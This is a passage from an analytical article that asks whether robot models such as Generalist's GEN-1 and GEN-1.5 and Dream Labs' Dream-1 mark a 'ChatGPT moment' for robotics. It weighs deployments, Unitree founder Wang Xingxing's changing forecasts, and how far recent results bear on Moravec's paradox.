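GEN-1.5 fits the comparison better. In August, Generalist again compared its model to GPT-3, this time on learning from a single example. GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy on a broad set of language tasks after one example, and GEN-1.5 completed 59% of its attempts after one demonstration. The tests share only the use of a single example, so the higher number doesn't mean GEN-1.5 learns better. GEN-1.5's 83% also isn't comparable to the 65% that GPT-3 reached with about 100 examples, because GPT-3 only read its examples, while GEN-1.5 adjusted its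 parameters.

Generalist has compared two successive models with GPT-3, for different reasons. Radical Ventures, which led the June funding round, calls GEN-1.5 "a parallel milestone". Ted Xiao, a researcher with no obvious stake in Generalist, said the sudden leap in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time, according to Li.

Jim Fan of Nvidia was "cautiously optimistic". He thought the result depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. If that data already includes thousands of zips, a demonstration with one more only indicates which familiar action to perform. Generalist partly agrees, describing this kind of learning as closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. GPT-3's examples often worked the same way, so Fan's point doesn't undermine the analogy, but it does limit what customers with very unusual tasks can expect.

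If GEN-1.5 is the counterpart of GPT-3, the counterpart of ChatGPT is still to come. OpenAI took two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, and in that time it trained its models to follow instructions and built a simple way to talk to them. The same interval would put robotics' ChatGPT moment in early 2029. AI development is faster now, but customers also have to buy and install robots.

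### One model, many jobs

The rise from 64% to 99% on three tasks was a real jump in capability. ChatGPT, by contrast, succeeded because of its user experience, as Fortune points out, and the underlying models had already existed for several years.

GEN-1 is more general than most robot software, because training for all six tasks started from the same pretrained network. Generalist doesn't say whether one set of parameters can perform all six after post-training, or whether each task has its own. This may not matter much to a factory that switches between boxes and phones, since loading another set of parameters is a small inconvenience.

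The larger difference from ChatGPT is that GEN-1 users have to collect data and wait for training when they want the robot to do a new job. ChatGPT users can type a request that OpenAI never anticipated and get an attempt within seconds. Spoken or typed requests could make the robot easier to direct, but Barry said in April that the company had done only "a little bit" with language.

New surroundings cause far less trouble than new tasks. Barry says his team no longer worries about changes of setting. Tasks transfer between the offices in California and Massachusetts without extra data. When a visitor asked what would happen in the dark, the team switched off the lights and the robot kept working.

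The company's best evidence for this is its live demonstration at GTC in March 2026. Universal Robots had invited Generalist to use a machine that didn't exist yet, and Generalist agreed only about a month before the show. The machine was running the packing task two days after it arrived at the Massachusetts office. The team then shipped it to California, where it packed its first box within a day. The team had three full working days for final preparations.

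Generalist says, without giving figures, that the robot performed identically at the show and in the company's offices. But the robot ran GEN-0, so the demonstration can't count as an achievement of GEN-1. (The GEN-1 post dates the show to March 2025, evidently by mistake, because it says the robot included improvements made since November 2025.) The demonstration does suggest that moving Generalist's software to a new pair of arms takes days, whereas installing an industrial robot can take months. But the company's own engineers did the work, for one task they had chosen, and visitors only watched.

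### Who could use it

Members of the public could give ChatGPT tasks of their own choosing, whereas GEN-1 went only to partners that Robotics & Automation News describes as selected. Generalist's April post gives no price, and the announcements listed on its website in early November 2026 still included no public service. GPT-3 had a waiting list, but it was still more open than GEN-1, because OpenAI published a detailed paper on the model and many outside developers soon had access to it.

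Another company came closer to open access in October. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced Dream-1, a model that anybody with a suitable robot can use over the internet, from $3 an hour. The robot sends its camera images and other readings to Dream Labs' computers, which send back instructions for how to move. The robot needs two arms with simple two-finger grippers, which Dream Labs says now cost as little as $2,000. The company promises that Dream-1 can handle robots and tasks that are new to it, without demonstrations or further training.

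Dream Labs calls Dream-1 a World Action Model. Such models predict how a scene will change as well as which movements to make, so they can learn from video without robots. The founders got the idea for the company from an earlier model, DreamZero, which they had adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. The robot then performed tasks that did not appear in that data.

The clips of Dream-1 show about a dozen outside testers giving their robots simple jobs, such as putting an apple on a plate, stacking cups and, at the Korean university KAIST, folding a box. In another clip, the model controls a PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago. Dream Labs describes "early signs" of this ability. The clips are little evidence of reliability, because the company plays the real-robot footage at four or eight times normal speed and picked up to five runs to show for each of the 27 simulated robots.

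Still, an outsider who doubts a claim about Dream-1 can pay for an hour of access and count the failures, which isn't possible with GEN-1. The same access to GEN-1 would quickly settle many of the open questions about its 99% success rate.

The two companies also disagree about who will buy robots first. Generalist aims at businesses, which already pay people to pack phones and fill kits. Dream Labs argues that businesses are the harder customers because they will compare the robot with a worker on cost, speed and reliability, while hobbyists and small teams will accept less. It cites the Microduck, a $399 walking toy from the AI company Hugging Face that sold more than 10,000 units in four days. ChatGPT spread in much the same way, among curious people who could tolerate mistakes. But the Microduck doesn't have to do any work, so its sales are weak evidence of demand for household robots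 that often fail.

### Customers and deployments

Barry had worked on many robots that proved hard to sell, and he says this shaped Generalist from the start. The company bases its benchmarks on tasks that people already pay for. It has copied partners' tasks exactly in its offices, sometimes with the partners' own parts, and tested its models on them. This makes the six demonstrations more relevant to business than most robot videos. But these tests are not deployments, and in April Barry said only that partners were getting excited about "how close we could be to deploying those".

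Generalist's funding announcement in June mentioned "data from real businesses", which suggests that some work with customers had begun, but it named only investors. As of early December 2026, neither Generalist nor anyone else appears to have named a customer that uses GEN-1 in production. Manufacturers often keep new equipment secret, so outsiders may not know about some deployments, but it would be hard to hide a product that was spreading the way ChatGPT did.

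Barry also explained why robots won't improve through use as easily as chatbots do. Companies often hope for a "data flywheel", in which customers generate data that improves the product, which then attracts more customers. He said many warehouses barely have an internet connection, let alone one that can carry huge amounts of video, and customers generally have no interest in training a supplier's robot. Generalist wants to design its product so that customers quickly see their own robots improve in return for their data.

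Several other companies can point to customers:

- Nomagic has deployed a vision-language-action model to paying warehouse customers, according to Fortune (2026). It starts with high accuracy on specific tasks and hopes to build up to a general system later.
- Autonomique has robots in full production at F&P Manufacturing, a Canadian supplier of car parts, says SRI, the research institute that licensed technology to it.
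- Spirit AI has tens of wheeled humanoids on production lines at the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com, which is also one of its investors.
- Skild AI, which makes software for many kinds of robots, has hundreds of machines running in factories and earned about $30 million in less than six months of 2025. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, gives these figures in a favourable article.

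These examples show that learned robot models have left the laboratory, but on a small scale. Several hundred robots are fewer than one in 5,000 of those now working in factories. Skild's co-founder, Abhinav Gupta, says that the ChatGPT moment is real but will arrive one deployment at a time. Robots may well spread that way, though "moment" suggests something more sudden.

No robot model could match ChatGPT's early growth, however good it was. ChatGPT's first million users already owned a computer or a phone, but a million two-armed robot stations would need 2 million arms, equal to 40% of all the robots in the world's factories. A fairer test of adoption is whether customers who try the robots order more, and nobody has published that information for GEN-1 either.

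### Wang Xingxing's changing forecast

Wang Xingxing runs Unitree, the Chinese company whose humanoid robots are famous for dancing and doing backflips. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their stock-market debut, he told a conference in Beijing that robotics' ChatGPT moment was still years away. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, called him "notably sober" compared with the mood around him, in a report carried by Euronext. Wang's forecast is more credible than a supplier's enthusiasm because caution did nothing to help Unitree's share price.

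Wang's test is that a robot should be able to enter an unfamiliar home and complete about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, reports that Wang expects this to take time because Unitree's robots are less efficient than human workers, they need retraining for every new task, and their movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". TrendForce's *Unitree Sees Embodied AI ‘ChatGPT Moment’ in 2–3 Years at Earliest* adds that he considers the biggest bottleneck to be limited generalisation, or difficulty coping with anything new.

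GEN-1 weakens the objection about the last few millimetres, at least for tasks Generalist has trained it on, because packing a phone requires that precision. The objection about retraining fully applies to GEN-1. GEN-1.5 needs less training but is far from passing Wang's test. Suppose a household chore consists of five short steps that succeed or fail independently. To complete the chore 80% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of 0.8^(1/5), or about 96%, at each step. At GEN-1.5's 59%, it would complete the chore only about 7% of the time, even with a demonstration of each step, which Wang's test doesn't allow.

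His predicted dates have changed a good deal. *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he also had an easier test, in which a humanoid hands a bottle of water to one person in a large group. On the day Generalist released GEN-1, he predicted the moment was two to three years away, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026).

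| When Wang spoke | His forecast | Dates it implies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One to five years | 2026 to 2030 |
| April 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |
| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | 2028 to 2036 |
| October 2026 | Perhaps one or two years | 2027 to 2028 |

Wang's forecast deserves little weight, because its far end moved by eight years in two months. One reason for the latest change, 胡 (2026) reports in *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, is that Unitree tried GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on its robots and found that it did fairly well. Wang now thinks that a GPT-7 released next year might solve the problem of robot intelligence directly, and he calls his earlier lack of faith in AI his biggest mistake. TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’ in the next one to two* and China Daily's *Unitree chief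 says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) give the same shorter estimate. Wang still lists generalisation and efficiency as unsolved.

Robots may not have to pass Wang's test to spread widely. At the same event in October, Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robot maker Sharpa, described a more modest goal in which customers would collect a little data with the company's tools, train the robot briefly and put it to work. Sharpa already has a robot making ice cream in a Shanghai shop and plans to place 30,000 in restaurants, shops and hotels. A robot that needs an hour of data per task, as GEN-1 does, could suit that kind of business if customers can do the training themselves.

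Wang's October forecast is less encouraging for Generalist than its early date suggests, because he expects the breakthrough to come from a general-purpose model, and Generalist trained GEN-1 almost entirely from scratch on manual tasks. Barry told Automated that reading Wikipedia will never make someone a good skier, and he thinks language can be added later to a model that has already learned about friction and contact.

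## What the demonstrations say about Moravec's paradox

Barry's remark about skiing relates to Moravec's paradox, an old observation in AI research named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Computers do well at things people find difficult, such as chess and algebra, and badly at things people hardly notice doing, such as picking up a chess piece. A pair of robot arms that folds 200 boxes in a row seems to be evidence against the paradox. How strong that evidence is depends on which version of the paradox is meant, because people use the name for several different claims.

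### Where the idea comes from

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard or impossible to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Narayanan (2026) quotes this central passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, but disputes the idea.

The early history of robotics had surprised Moravec. *The Universal Robot*, his paper from the early 1990s, describes how researchers in the 1970s attached cameras and arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed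 in the moves, but a robot that moved the pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

Moravec attributed the contrast to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, and natural selection has adapted large parts of the brain to those tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view people are still not very good at it. People misjudge how hard these tasks are because they compare themselves with one another. Picking up a cup seems easier than playing chess because almost everyone can do it and few people play chess well.

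Generalist connects the paradox with the older idea of tacit knowledge, which Michael Polanyi described in 1966. People acquire this knowledge by doing and can't easily put it into words, as with riding a bicycle or kneading dough. This explains why programmers struggle to write down how to fold a shirt, but it doesn't rule out a machine learning to fold one from examples. GEN-1 learned from recordings of people's hands, so nobody had to put the knowledge into words.

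### What Moravec did and didn't claim

One version of the paradox is that machines lag behind people in physical skill. Another is that physical skill takes more computation than reasoning. In popular use, the name often suggests that the lag is permanent.

Moravec believed that machines lagged behind people at perceiving and moving in large part because they had too little computing power. He compared the nerve cells in the retina that detect edges and motion with computer programs that do the same job, and concluded that matching one retina takes about a billion calculations a second. He estimated that matching the whole brain would take ten thousand times as many. He also estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

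But Moravec expected the lag to be temporary. He predicted robots with a reptile's abilities by about 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, that rehearse tasks in simulation by 2030, and that also reason by 2040. His example of the learning stage is a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow and gradually learns to chop with its other hand. Barry tells a similar story about one of Generalist's early models, which picked up a bag with the hand it hadn't used in training. A GEN-1 that folds boxes reliably is therefore the kind of progress Moravec predicted, though it came some years later than he expected.

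### Who applied it to Generalist's robots

Generalist has cited the paradox twice, both times before GEN-1. In the GEN-0 announcement, the company used it to explain why small networks stopped improving. In an essay on physical commonsense, the company used it to argue that text and pictures from the internet can't teach a robot to handle a slipping object. Both arguments support the company's strategy of training large models on recordings of work done by hand.

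Neither the GEN-1 announcement nor the launch post from the investor boldstart mentions Moravec, though boldstart's post uses the phrase "ChatGPT moment". As of early December 2026, no established news outlet appears to have written that GEN-1 weakens the paradox. Viewers may conclude from the videos that the paradox is "giving way", but neither Generalist nor its main backers seem to have argued this.

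Other people have applied the paradox to robots in general. Fortune (2025) quotes Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, as saying that "what looks easy is really hard". She compared a backflip with climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. Unlike Moravec's comparison, hers involves only physical tasks, but it still fits robots well. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at a sporting event in August broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

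### How far GEN-1 narrows the lag

The robots of the 1970s are a good baseline because one of GEN-1's tasks is a version of theirs. They took hours to pick up a few blocks, while GEN-1 packed over 1,800 in a row without help. GEN-1 also folds cartons and fits phones into cases, which no one-year-old can do. The lag has shrunk a great deal on short, repeated jobs at a table.

Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Selective filming can't explain GEN-1's long runs, since a robot that usually fails would never fold 200 boxes in a row. But the runs are weak evidence of the range of tasks and settings it can handle, because GEN-1's arms stayed at their table and engineers picked each task in advance. A one-year-old can crawl across a strange room, find a toy under a blanket and pick it up, without an hour of training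 on that toy.

Rodney Brooks made a similar point to Scientific American after a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. He said seeing a machine do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human". Somebody who can fold 200 boxes without a mistake can also wrap a present, but for GEN-1 that would be a new task and would need new recordings.

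### The Robot Olympics

A set of tasks that the robot's makers didn't choose would be a better test of its range. Benjie Holson, the roboticist whom Brooks quoted on towel folding, published one in September 2025. It has 15 household challenges, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five categories, and Holson demonstrated them himself. The rules of *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* require the robot to work autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and allow it up to ten times as long as Holson took.

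Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported its results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company had trained a model based on π0.6 separately for each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks.

| Category | Hardest task completed | What happened with the gold task |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Completed |
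| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve of a dress shirt |
| Tools | Using a key | Completed |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog mess with a bag | The robot peeled an orange, but only with a tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan | Completed |

The robots were unreliable, succeeding in 52% of attempts and getting 72% of the way through a task on average. GEN-1's 99% success rate is far higher, but it comes from three tasks that Generalist chose, while Holson chose his to be just beyond what robots could do. No published robot has yet combined GEN-1's reliability with progress on tasks as hard as Holson's.

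Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He had also assumed that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robot has no force sensors. It judges force from visual cues in its camera images, such as a knife bending as it presses on the bread. This is further evidence that robots can do some delicate work with less touch sensing than Brooks's argument suggests.

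Robots have continued to complete the remaining tasks. On 10 April 2026, eight days after the GEN-1 release, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange without a tool. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away; he used to say at least 15. He warns that Physical Intelligence's robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

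### Is it a shortage of data?

Physical Intelligence concludes from its results that manual skill was hard for machines because they lacked examples, and that robots will acquire it as companies collect them. The web is full of text about mathematics and law, but people rarely write instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because they know how to do it without being able to explain it.

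Generalist's own comparison supports this. The company trained a standard image-and-text model on the same tasks, without the earlier robot training. That model completed none of them and averaged 9% progress. GEN-0, which was trained on a different kind of data, also did far better with pretraining than without it.

Data can't be the whole explanation, though. A 20-year-old has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the half million hours in GEN-1's recordings, yet can learn to take the pads off a vacuum cleaner by watching someone do it once. People evidently learn much more from each hour than the network does, and evolution is a plausible reason.

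Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, refines the evolutionary account to fit this. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and storing their strengths would take about 100 terabytes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain the skills. Evolution must have improved the brain's structure and how it learns. Moravec's "billion years of experience" would then have given us mostly a talent for quickly learning to handle things, and every child still has to practise.

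Erdil also uses the paradox to make a forecast. People consider a task hard when the best performers are much better than typical ones, as in mathematical research. Such gaps suggest that natural selection has not had long to improve the skill, so AI should master it sooner. He therefore expected AI to automate much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Nearly two years later, his predicted order has held up well.

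### Does handwork need more computation?

Generalist's evidence on computation comes from GEN-0, whose one-billion-parameter version stopped improving while larger versions kept learning. Researchers had seen the same plateau in language models, but at about ten million parameters. Generalist suggests that a model may need to be larger to keep improving with more data when it is learning physical skills, and says this echoes Moravec.

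The hundredfold difference isn't a comparison of handwork with reasoning, because the small language models were predicting text, which is very different from proving a theorem. The size at which a network stops improving also depends on the amount and variety of its training data. Nobody appears to have made a proper comparison, which would mean training networks of several sizes on a reasoning task and a manual one, and finding the smallest that matches people at each.

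Comparing the sizes of today's models isn't a fair test of the paradox either. The sizes seem, if anything, to be evidence against it, since π0.7 folds shirts with about five billion parameters, while the leading general-purpose models are too large to run on board a robot. But those models do far more than play checkers, and π0.7 can't do nearly as much as human hands.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power has held up better than his timetable. By 2000, in *Ripples and Puddles*, he had raised it to about 100 trillion calculations a second. Erdil estimates 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion, and notes that one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, has similar raw power. If these figures are roughly right, engineers have had enough computing power for several years, yet robots still lack a child's general skill, so what is missing must be mostly data and learning methods.

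### A general-purpose model takes up a brush

Moravec doubted that engineers could achieve physical skill by starting from reasoning. In his 2000 essay, he compared reasoning to ripples on the surface of a deep pool, with perception and movement in the depths, and asked whether a pool can fill from the surface down. He expected reasoning programs to continue to lack common sense, "let alone sensory understanding".

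GPT-6 Astra suggests that it can, at least to some extent. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and promoted it mainly for work on computers. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes people connecting it to robots. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth attempt it had painted the bridge very well. Others had it sort blocks and slice cucumbers. Astra was briefly the top-rated model on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that combines simulated and real tests, ahead of specialised models such as π0.5.

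Language models have helped control robots since 2022, but mostly as planners. A model could list fetching a rag as a step in cleaning up a spill, but other software had to direct the robot to pick up the rag. Astra itself specifies where the gripper should go.

Astra also pauses for seconds at a time to think. If folding a box took 20 movements and Astra thought for three seconds before each, the pauses alone would last a minute, five times as long as GEN-1 needs for the whole fold. Paint and blocks stay put during a pause, but a vacuum cleaner that had started to topple would hit the table before the next command arrived. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra is "not very useful" for robotics yet, but that its ability had shocked people in the field.

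Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and a robot would still need its own small model in case the internet connection fails. They disagree partly about speed, which engineers have often improved quickly.

Other general-purpose models are improving too. Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training can sometimes move a plate from a counter to a stove. The highest score on its robot tests was 0.389, compared with 0.115 for the older Claude Opus 4. None of the models it tested could control a humanoid without a separately trained controller.

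### Did researchers choose the evidence?

Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox and that it mostly reflects what AI researchers find interesting. Researchers don't discuss tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and they make little progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so people and machines seem to have opposite strengths.

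A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Imagine 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. Now suppose researchers talk about all 50 tasks where people and machines differ, but only one in five of the rest. Among the 60 tasks they discuss, the correlation is

(5 × 5 − 25 × 25)/(30 × 30) ≈ −0.67.

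In the full set, what is hard for people is not usually easy for machines, but anyone who knew only those 60 would conclude that it is.

The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes much the same argument, but only about the popular version of the paradox, in which tasks that are hard for humans are easy for machines and vice versa. Moravec's own claim was narrower. He compared reasoning with perception and movement, and his robots did take hours to pick up blocks. A commenter said that Moravec's original paradox still held because computer vision remained behind human sight.

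Regardless of which tasks researchers discuss, one reason chess is easier for a machine than folding shirts is that the machine receives a complete description of the board. A computer can store the position of every piece in 32 bytes. The 21,000 numbers that describe a crumpled T-shirt take up over 1,000 times as much space at two bytes each, and the camera can't measure most of them, so a machine that folds shirts has to work with a partial description.

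Narayanan's warning about prediction is harder to rebut. People cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, and nobody could have used the paradox to predict when the advance would come. Narayanan concludes that counting on robotics to stay hard is "false comfort". Holson's experience supports this conclusion. Holson, an expert, deliberately chose difficult tasks, and robots completed most of them within three months.

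Narayanan thinks it is more useful to distinguish closed problems, which have fixed rules and quick feedback, from open ones. He wrote before GEN-1, but its results fit this distinction well. Folding one kind of box at one table is about as closed as manual work gets, and anyone can see at once whether the box is shut. Robots are much worse at tidying a stranger's living room, which is a much more open problem.

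He also wrote in January 2026 that AI was far from replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research. That claim quickly became outdated in mathematics, where AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs also fit his distinction, because a computer can check every step of a proof, but no program can confirm as easily that a robot has made a bed properly.

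### Where the gap is now

Astra allows an unusually direct comparison because the same model has attempted both abstract puzzles and physical tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in a set of puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. With a robot arm, it is slower than almost anyone. Part of the gap comes from having to act in time with the arm, since the puzzles wait for each move.

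In December 2025, Physical Intelligence illustrated the paradox by noting that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil. Within a year, models had moved from competition problems to open problems, and one of them had painted a bridge. Machines have improved quickly at both intellectual and physical tasks, so the gap between the two has not simply closed, even though robots can do far more than before.

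Holson's second set of challenges shows how much ordinary handwork robots have yet to master. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he asks for robots that can open a granola bar, hammer in a nail and put a cover on a duvet, for which he allows 46 minutes. Moravec compared machines with a one-year-old in 1988, and Holson thinks robots now have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".
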